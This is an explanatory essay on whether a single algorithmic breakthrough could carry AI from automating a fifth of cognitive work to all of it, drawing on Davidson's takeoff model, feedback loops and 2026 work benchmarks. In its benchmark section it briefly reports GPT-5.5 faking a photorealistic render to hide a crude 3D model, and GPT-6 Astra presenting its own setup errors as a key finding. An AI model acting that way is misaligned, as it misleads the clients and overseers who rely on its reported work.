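# Could one algorithmic breakthrough cause a jump in AI capabilities once part of human labour is automated?

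## What is the claim, and in what terms is it made?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the intellectual work that people are paid to do, and forecasters disagree about how it will come to do the rest. Some expect AI to keep improving roughly along its past trend, taking on more tasks as it does. Others expect a jump once AI does part of human work. In this scenario, a laboratory finds one new method of building AI systems, and within months their capabilities rise as much as they otherwise would in years, enough for AI to do most or all of the remaining work.

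An algorithmic breakthrough is a single identifiable change of method that brings a far larger gain than an ordinary improvement. The claim could fail if the work left to people is so much harder than the work AI can do that even a very large gain falls short, if single discoveries are almost never large enough, or if they take years to have their full effect. Another part of the claim is that AI systems able to help with AI research might find a breakthrough sooner than people would alone.

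### Training, computation and algorithms

Most leading AI systems are built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable values called parameters. These start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. In each step of training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the computer compares those probabilities with the actual next token. The size of the error is called the loss. The computer then shifts each parameter slightly up or down, whichever would have reduced the loss. As this repeats over trillions of tokens, the loss falls and the model gains abilities such as translating or writing programs. Developers usually add further stages, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

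The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP is two OOMs larger than one of 10^24.

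Developers can lower the loss by using more computation ("compute"), on a bigger model or more text, or by using the same compute better. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave the influential advice to put most of a growing compute budget into more parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that this better split, with no change in the chips, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

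That factor, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. For improvements that developers make after training, it is how much extra training compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) explains.

The gain from a new method can depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent. Their main example is the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a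 modest loss target and 29-fold at a more demanding one. These were tiny models of under 30 million parameters, so the increase is more informative than the exact figures. A scale-dependent method can therefore look unremarkable in a small initial experiment but give a much larger gain in a large training run.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. Suppose a laboratory trained its last model with 10^25 FLOP, and for the next one it has 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Its effective compute rises sixfold, to 6 × 10^25 in old-method FLOP. That is about 0.8 orders of magnitude, of which 0.3 comes from the extra physical compute and 0.5 from the method. A breakthrough with a gain of 100 would add two orders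 of magnitude with no extra physical compute.

Effective compute is a convenient unit, but converting a new method into a quantity of FLOP assumes that the old method could have matched it with enough compute. Davidson makes this assumption explicit: in that framework, some amount of compute, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to match human professionals with 2020 algorithms. If a new method does something the old one could not do at any scale, its compute-equivalent gain is not finite and the conversion fails. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, also points out that algorithms may advance faster at making existing capabilities cheaper than at producing new ones. Effective compute combines the two, but only new capabilities support the claim at issue.

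### What counts as partial automation

Partial automation means that AI could readily do some share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, but not all of them. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, plus the brain's contribution to physical work.

In Davidson's report, AI can "readily perform" a task if the engineering and workflow changes needed to use it would be profitable and could be finished within a year once an organisation made them a priority. For example, a system that reads and sorts an insurance company's claims letters well in a demonstration but needs three years of reorganisation does not meet this definition. AI can "readily automate" a task only if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone who does that work. If 50,000 people sort such letters and the available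 chips can run the equivalent of 5,000, AI can readily perform the task but cannot readily automate it.

Neither condition requires any company to have made the change. Regulation or inertia could keep all 50,000 people in their jobs, so employment figures are a poor guide to how far partial automation has progressed.

Davidson starts from the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and calls the choice fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect one isolated success, such as driving, while at 50% the world might already have changed radically. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year.

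The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which effective training compute must grow to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Nobody has measured this gap, but Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

All of this concerns labour in general. AI research is a small part of the economy with its own mix of tasks, many of them programming, and the share that AI can do there may be much larger than the share elsewhere. Davidson gives the example of AI that can readily automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy when it has already automated 40% of those in research and development. The share in the wider economy measures how much labour is left to automate, while the share in research affects how soon someone finds a way to automate the rest.

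*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks that AI researchers use, from the broad ones on which most economic value depends. Progress in one kind need not carry over to the other. A method could produce a large gain in narrow capabilities without much changing the work of accountants or lawyers.

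### Jumps, fast trends and loops

A discontinuity is a jump above an earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, part of a project that has looked for such jumps across the history of technology, gives an example. A quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

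AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it amounts to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. That threshold is too high for the present question. Davidson estimates that human investment, without help from AI, would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year on average. At that pace, a breakthrough that crossed a four-OOM gap overnight would be an eight-year discontinuity, which is below the threshold. If effective compute were growing by a full OOM a year, the same breakthrough would be only a four-year one. So the faster ordinary progress is, the smaller the jump in years from any given discovery.

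People often confuse jumps with fast but continuous progress and with self-reinforcing loops. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate questions and illustrates all four combinations, though it notes that many writers use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. Three hypothetical series of a capability index show that a jump, fast continuous progress and a self-reinforcing loop can each occur without the other two.

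| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 100 | 102 | 104 | 126 | 128 | 130 |
| Fast trend only | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Loop only | 100 | 102 | 105 | 109 | 115 | 122 |

In the first row, the index gains two points every year, plus another twenty in year 3 from a new method. That year therefore brings eleven years of progress at the usual pace, which is a ten-year discontinuity. In the second row, developers double their spending on chips every year and the index doubles with it. It ends at 32 times its starting value, but the last three numbers could have been predicted from the first three. In the third row, the number of researchers and chips stays constant, while AI's contribution to research raises the growth rate from 2% in the first year to 6% in the fifth. No single year stands out, and the index grows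 less over the five years than in either of the other rows.

The loop that matters most here is the software feedback loop: AI improving the algorithms from which better AI is made, without more chips. A loop of this kind can exist and still come to very little. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which research improves it, and $C$ for the capability of AI. With people and chips held fixed, growth in $A$ speeds itself up only if

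$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of further ones. The product is the effect that runs through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. To use invented numbers, suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The sum is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the growth rate declines over time even though AI contributes at every step. If research came to respond twice as strongly to capability, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

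AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can) argues that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but adds that a loop that sped up enough would feel much like one to the people living through it. The numbers alone may not distinguish a strong loop from a fast trend, because they differ in their cause. To tell them apart, one would have to know whether growth would keep accelerating if spending stopped rising.

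### Where the question comes from

The loop is the oldest of these ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from that debate, lists both cycles (loops, in the terms used above) and insights (which are much closer to breakthroughs) as sources of discontinuity, so the confusion between jumps and loops dates back at least to 2008.

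Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) framed the matter in terms of speed, meaning the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) shifted attention to earlier systems, predicting that merely very powerful AI would precede incredibly powerful AI by some years. A later forum post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, describes how the debate then moved from "fast or slow" to "continuous or discontinuous". Davidson's 2023 report supplied the range from 20% to 100% automation and the unit for measuring it. In the report's simulation, however, capabilities rise smoothly with research effort, without jumps. Davidson allowed for breakthroughs afterwards by adjusting the results by eye.

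## How could one improvement turn partial automation into full automation?

Davidson's simulation contains no breakthroughs, but it supplies most of the parts for an argument that one could carry AI from a share of human work to nearly all of it. The argument has five steps:

1. The share of cognitive tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. A breakthrough multiplies effective compute at a stroke, without new chips or more money.
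3. The effective FLOP gap is narrow enough for one such multiplication to cover most or all of it.
4. A laboratory can train a model with the new method, and run enough copies of it, within months.
5. If part of the gap remains, AI that now does a larger share of AI research helps to close it quickly.

If all five steps hold, a laboratory could begin a year with AI that does a fifth of cognitive work and end it with AI that does almost all of it. Strength in some steps can make up for weakness in others. For example, a breakthrough too small to automate the remaining work by itself might still be enough if AI then helps enough with further research. A very large breakthrough would not need that help.

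### From effective compute to tasks

The simulation, known as the Full Takeoff Model, joins two earlier lines of work. As *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains, one is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates the computation needed to train human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain. The other is a set of economic models of automation. The simulation moves forward in small steps of time, and each step begins with the same product:

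$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on FLOP}$$

The result determines which tasks AI can do in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms. Automating those tasks changes how fast the three factors grow before the next step.

In the model, the factors multiply, so a tenfold better algorithm raises capabilities as much as a tenfold larger budget. But budgets and chips take years to grow tenfold, whereas someone could in principle find the algorithm next week.

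Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36, both counted in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. The higher number is ten times Cotra's median estimate for AI that transforms the economy, because doing every task is harder. Both numbers are far above the largest training run of 2022, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but only their ratio matters for the effect of a breakthrough.

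Suppose, as a simplification, that the share of tasks rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. A breakthrough with compute-equivalent gain $G$ that arrives when AI can do 20% of tasks then takes it to

$$20\% + 80\% \times \frac{\log_{10} G}{\text{gap in OOMs}}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. The next table gives the result for several gains and for gaps across the range that Davidson finds plausible.

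| Gain from the breakthrough | Gap of 1 OOM | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 39% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A tenfold improvement would bring full automation if the gap is one order of magnitude, and would get halfway there if the gap is two. If the gap is four, which is the best guess, a tenfold improvement would only raise automation from 20% to 40%, and a single breakthrough would have to be a 10,000-fold improvement to close the gap alone.

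In the full version of Davidson's study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, the model's curve gets steeper. Each additional OOM unlocks more tasks than the last, on the grounds that the earlier OOMs had unlocked very few tasks of economic value. As an invented example, if every tenfold increase multiplied the share of tasks AI can do by about 1.5, the share would go from 20% to 30%, 45%, 67% and finally 100%. A tenfold improvement at the start would add 10 percentage points, which might look like a good year of ordinary progress, but the same improvement when AI could already do 67% of tasks would let it do all the rest.

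### Why the starting point matters

Even if every tenfold improvement adds the same number of points, its effect on output depends on how much AI could already do. Davidson explains this using a simplified version of the model with only people and AI.

Imagine 100 people working on ten equally important tasks, ten people on each. AI takes over two of the tasks, and the twenty people who did them move to the other eight, which now have 12.5 people each. If AI does at least as much on each of its two tasks as 12.5 people would, total output rises by a factor of at least 1.25. In general, automating a share $x$ of tasks this way raises output by a factor of at least $1/(1-x)$.

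AI may do much more than that on its tasks, since it is easier to add copies of a program than to add people. How much this helps depends on how badly the tasks that people still do hold everything else back. In Davidson's formula, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise output by more than

$$\frac{1}{(1-x)^{\,1 + 1/(-\rho)}}$$

where $\rho$, a negative number, describes how well plenty of work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. His best guess of −0.5 gives an exponent of 3. With $\rho$ at −1 the exponent would be 2. With a very large negative $\rho$ it would approach 1, so that extra AI labour beyond the minimum would add nothing, like extra bricklayers on a site with no mortar. Davidson considers some evidence on the strength of this bottleneck but calls it only weakly relevant, so the exponent is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

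The usual economic function behind these two bounds also gives the values between them. If AI does $k$ times as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, output rises by

$$\frac{1}{1-x}\left[(1-x) + x\,k^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

| Share of tasks automated | AI matches people on each task | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 100 times as much | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
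| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 7.2 | 12 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 24 | 64 | 125 |

With a four-OOM gap, a tenfold improvement moves AI down one row. Going from 20% to 40% automation raises the upper bound from 1.95 to 4.6, a factor of 2.4. Going from 60% to 80% raises it from 15.6 to 125, a factor of eight. The later step has a larger effect because it halves the work left to people, while the earlier one cuts it by a quarter. If the exponent were 2 instead of 3, the step from 60% to 80% would raise the upper bound only fourfold, from 6.25 to 25.

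Reaching the values in the right-hand column takes an enormous number of AI copies. In the example with 100 people, once AI does eight of the ten tasks, each remaining task has 50 people on it. AI then has to do the work of 400 people just to match that staffing on its eight tasks. Reaching 64 takes the equivalent of 40,000 workers, and getting within 10% of 125 takes about 2.2 million.

That sounds out of reach for the whole economy, but AI research is a small field. Davidson estimates that when the first AI able to do every cognitive task finishes training, the chips available then could run about ten trillion copies of it. When he wrote, only tens of thousands of people were working on the software of leading AI systems. A breakthrough would bring such an AI sooner, when the world had fewer chips, so fewer copies could run unless each one also needed less compute. Even with a thousandth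 of the expected chips, though, there could be about ten billion copies. According to Davidson, there may be too few chips to speed up research much if human-level AI takes less than about 10^28 FLOP to train.

At 100% the formula divides by zero, because no human task is left to limit output. Davidson's full model avoids this by adding tasks that neither people nor AI can do, such as those that need machines. In research on algorithms, the equivalent limit is computing power for experiments. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no additional machines would raise world output only about sixfold, but progress in chip research about a hundredfold. So the 125 in the table is not a forecast for the economy. The formula is more useful for research, where it gives the increase in work done per year, but that increase is short-term because each advance makes the next one harder.

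### How fast the model gets there without a breakthrough

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, rising investment alone takes about 12 years to close the gap. AI's help with research and its contribution to economic growth cut this to about five.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random between cautious and aggressive values. The median time from 20% to full automation was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This tended to remove the widest gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

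Some of these simulated transitions are so fast that they could be mistaken for the result of a breakthrough. Most of those that take less than a year result from a narrow gap combined with a rapid rise in spending. A laboratory that used a tiny fraction of the world's chips for its largest training run one year can use a much larger fraction the next. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that the transition takes less than a year even if progress is continuous, so a very fast transition would not prove that anyone had made a large discovery.

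The same results give a rough estimate of how much time a breakthrough would save. Four OOMs in five years is an average of 0.8 OOMs a year, so a tenfold improvement would save about 15 months and a hundredfold improvement about two and a half years. If progress came from investment alone, which would take 12 years, the same improvements would save three and six years. AI's help with research therefore both strengthens and weakens the case for a jump. It makes it easier to close whatever part of the gap a breakthrough leaves, but it also means that the world would have closed the rest fairly soon without the breakthrough.

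### Adding breakthroughs by hand

The model assumes smooth progress, so a single discovery that multiplies effective compute by 100 cannot occur in any of its 10,000 simulations, and they provide no evidence on how likely one is. The model can produce something like a jump only if the gap is narrow, such as one order of magnitude, because ordinary progress then crosses it quickly.

To account for this, Davidson tentatively put about 6% on a discontinuity of more than ten years around the human range of abilities. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a transition in under a year, mostly for a jump that would carry AI quickly across even a large gap. Together with the 15% from continuous progress, this gives roughly a 25% chance of a transition in under a year. That is consistent with his final distribution, which has a 20% chance of a transition within 0.8 years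 and a median of three years. The median hardly moved because he also expected the transition to take about 30% longer in general, due to delays that the model leaves out, such as the time it takes to gather data and put AI to use.

The 6% covers only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, so it is not the probability that a breakthrough completes automation. At half an OOM a year, ten years of progress is a 100,000-fold gain, which is more than the entire best-guess gap. A breakthrough with a 5,000-fold gain would take AI from 20% to 94% of tasks on the straight line and still be too small to count towards the 6%. The extra ten points are closer to the question, since they concern how long the transition takes and have no minimum size of jump. But they are a judgement about several kinds of discontinuity, and a new algorithm is only one of them.

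Davidson's number is 6%, rather than 1% or 30%, because he finds the specific arguments for a discontinuity unconvincing but notes, in his strongest case for a fast transition, that discontinuities "aren't that rare" in general. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists the "jumpiness" of algorithmic progress among its open questions, including what fraction of past gains came in unusually large steps. According to the report, the answer would inform whether to put more probability on large jumps. The 6% is therefore best treated as provisional, since it could change a good deal in either direction with evidence about past improvements.

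### Objections to the model

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft makes the most direct objection. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new prompting trick or a change of architecture had taken AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer saw this as a difference in kind, like the difference between a snap judgement and deliberate reasoning, which would not show up in any measure of how efficiently an algorithm uses compute.

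Davidson partly concedes this. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the first algorithm to achieve a new capability often uses orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have needed. It calls this "at odds with our formalism", in which the compute needed for any capability, old or new, falls gradually from year to year. For example, the chess program Stockfish, from 2021, could match the play of Fritz, from 1998, with two to three orders of magnitude less compute, but Fritz would have needed more than ten orders of magnitude more compute to match Stockfish. Because 23 years of work separate the two programs, the comparison isn't evidence about a single breakthrough, but it does show that effective compute is a weak measure of new capabilities. Davidson asks for a better framework without offering one, and accepts that it might imply that even 10^36 FLOP would not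 have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

If no such trick appears, the same reviewer expects a slower transition than Davidson does, because the gap may be wider than four orders of magnitude. On that view, the three-year median falls between two quite different possibilities: a discovery brings full automation early, or AI still needs much more progress to reach it.

A second objection from the *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is about the multiplication itself. If an improvement is scale-dependent, multiplying by a fixed software factor underestimates it. The reviewer takes scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers from a 2021 paper by Droppo and Elibol and derives that, for a Transformer trained with compute $C$, the gain over the LSTM is

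$$\left(\frac{C}{3.5 \times 10^{18}}\right)^{0.18}$$

The gain from the breakthrough is a factor of about 10 at 10^24 FLOP, 260 at 10^32 and 1,400 at 10^36. Someone who measured the gain at the scale of 2022 and assumed it was constant would underestimate it by a factor of about 150 at 10^36 FLOP. With three such breakthroughs, the error would be a factor of several million.

This argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but the size it estimates is doubtful. It extends two fitted curves across many untested orders of magnitude. It also treats 10^36 as physical compute, although part of that number is supposed to come from better software, so the real training runs would be smaller and so would the gains. The *Takeoff speeds report* accepts that some progress in algorithms probably depends on moving to larger amounts of compute, but uses this against a different claim, that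 a software feedback loop could keep going on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms help mainly when run on more hardware, such a loop will run out of gains sooner. The same dependence on scale strengthens the case for a jump at a laboratory whose compute is growing fast.

The reviewer also complains that the default model ignores the option of giving AI more time to think. Davidson agrees that this matters and estimates that it could cut the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. He says that including it brings full automation forward by about five years in his best guess. So the model can, after all, represent a breakthrough that suddenly lets AI make good use of long thinking time. It would have the same effect as making the training run 10 to 1,000 times larger, which on the straight line is enough to take AI from 20% to between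 40% and 80% of tasks. However, in Davidson's illustration, a training run ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much thinking time for each answer, which leaves fewer chips for running copies of the AI.

Others doubt the model's starting numbers. The reviewer would not be surprised if artificial networks could do what the brain does with 1% as many connections, which would put them within one order of magnitude of the systems of the time. niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, also thinks the transition could be much faster than Davidson's median, partly because the model assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Davidson tested a version of this by lowering the median compute needed to train human-level AI from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP. The median transition fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.5. Progress in these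 runs is still continuous, but lower requirements leave less room for a wide gap, so a much smaller breakthrough could cross it.

The remaining objection is that inventions take time to put to use. The *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that runaway growth is only possible if this lag shrinks towards zero, and that the model assumes there is no lag. Davidson replies that he expects short lags in AI research and chip production, because there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations. That is plausible for software that a laboratory uses itself, but a breakthrough in training also needs a new training run, which Davidson acknowledges can take months. In other work the wait could be longer. The model's measure of automation allows up to a year for reorganisation, so a breakthrough could take AI from 20% to 100% of tasks by that measure while most offices went on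 working as before.

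## How much labour is automated now, and how wide is the remaining gap?

The argument for a jump begins once AI can do about a fifth of cognitive work. Davidson put the 2023 share at under 1%, reasoning that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, while estimates of the whole AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. The share is higher in late 2026, but nobody has measured it directly. The closest substitutes are tests of AI on work that people are normally paid to do.

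### Tests on paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a set of 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, such as 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate a computer, receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

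When the index launched, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or 6 in 240. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, or 38 in 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. With so few projects, chance could move Fable 5's score by about five percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the rise, but a better test set-up probably explains some of it. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI now criticises each draft so that the first can revise it.

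Humans still have to evaluate the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen how crude it was.

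Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people on GDPval, an OpenAI test from autumn 2025, according to *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The test covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience designed the tasks, and expert graders compared AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. At about the same time, the best agent on the RLI produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The results probably differ mainly because GDPval's prompts included all the necessary context. Models did worse in occupations that involve working out what a client wants or building relationships over time.

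OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That gain alone doesn't show how close either model is to a professional standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that this lead is on the test's partial-credit measure. A model could gain points on that measure without completing any more assignments well enough to be used.

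In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the work of their own research organisation, including graphic design and the planning of experiments. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that the organisation applies to its employees, but all of their work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing in a pilot experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In a later round, none of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

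### Has AI reached a fifth of cognitive work?

None of these scores measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that this share counts the smallest steps of a job. The RLI's automation rate counts whole projects, so in this respect it understates the share. An AI that does nine of a project's ten steps perfectly and fails at the tenth gets no credit on the RLI, although by Davidson's definition it might have automated most of the work.

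In other respects the index overstates how much labour is automated, because it leaves out projects that involve contact with clients, physical labour or results that take months to judge, while Davidson's measure leaves out only purely physical work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession.

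The share of all labour that AI can do depends heavily on how much computer work it can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that work done on a computer earns 40% of all pay, and that AI can do 30% of that work and 2% of everything else. Weighted by pay, AI could then do 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 13%, of all work. If AI could do half of the computer work, the total would be about 21%. The tests don't distinguish between these two cases. AI can clearly do some paid work to a professional standard, so partial automation has begun, but the true share could be above or below 20%.

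### Ability, use and replacement

Measures of how much people use AI don't establish how much labour is automated either, because ability, use and replacement are different quantities. Suppose a company has ten bookkeepers who each spend a fifth of their time matching invoices to payments. If AI can do the matching, it can do 20% of their work. If only three of them use it for this, it does 6%. If all ten use it but the company gives them other work in the time they save, it hasn't replaced any of them.

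The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, so a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has handed a department over to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index is more detailed, because it matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of about 20,000 work tasks. In the first edition, from February 2025, 37.2% of queries concerned computing and mathematics, according to SMARTmania's Czech summary, *Revoluce (zatím) odložena*. In 57% of conversations people worked with the AI, and in 43% the AI did the task directly. AI had a part in a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, according to Bug's Croatian summary, *Anthropicov Ekonomski indeks, prvi sustavan pregled utjecaja AI-ja na tržište rada*.

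These figures are nearly two years old and describe the users of a single product, some of whom were not at work. The 43% is a share of conversations, so it would be the same whether those conversations made up a thousandth of the world's cognitive work or half of it.

AI use can even accompany more paid work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Counting users would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many people AI has replaced. The study doesn't prove that AI creates work, though, since clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

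Whether a jump is possible depends on how much labour AI is able to automate, rather than how much it has already replaced. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers a case in which replacement could lag behind ability and then catch up quickly if adoption gets faster as AI improves. Low replacement in 2026 is therefore compatible with either a narrow or a wide gap.

### Davidson's evidence on the gap

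Davidson estimated the effective FLOP gap from five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation, and the limits of AI in 2023 | Under about 9 | Upper limit |
| How AI's capabilities rise with training compute | About 5 | Rough comparison |
| How ability varies with brain size | About 2 | Rough comparison |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | Direction only |
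| Tasks with long horizons | Over 5 | Lower limit, on one assumption |
| Overall | About 4 (range 1 to 8) | Judgement |

If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, and the largest training run so far used 3 × 10^24 without reaching 20% of tasks, the gap between 20% and full automation must be less than about 11.5 orders of magnitude. (Davidson gives 7.5 here, which looks like a slip.) He also guessed that a model trained with 300 times as much compute, or about 10^27 FLOP, would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the upper limit to nine. Both limits depend on the 10^36 figure, which is itself very uncertain.

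Davidson estimated the effect of training compute partly by comparing two early OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger, and he guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more increases of that size, or about five OOMs (300 × 300 = 90,000). He also looked at projections of when larger models would solve various language benchmarks. Some benchmarks looked likely to be solved with about four OOMs less compute than others, and he expected a wider spread for economic tasks because they are more varied.

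The brain-size estimate starts from data suggesting that a 10% increase in human brain size adds about five IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 successive 10% increases, so it would add about 120 points, which Davidson considers enough to cross the gap, though he calls this "extrapolating heroically". If a model with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as much data, it takes 100 times the training compute, so the gap is two OOMs. If it learns from the same amount of experience, as a person with a larger brain does, the gap is one OOM.

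Because it is difficult to automate only part of a job, AI must be more capable before it automates much labour, which leaves a smaller gap to full automation. Suppose a claims handler reads letters, phones customers and approves payments. An AI that can only read letters might save too little to justify reorganising the work around it. AI would then do almost none of this job in practice until it could do nearly all of it. If many jobs are like this, AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks is already close to being able to perform them all.

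Long tasks are a reason to think the gap is wider. A model can learn to predict the next word from examples that take seconds, but to learn to run a month-long project, it might have to work for the equivalent of a month before finding out how well it did. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude. This estimate applies only if short examples are enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest need long ones.

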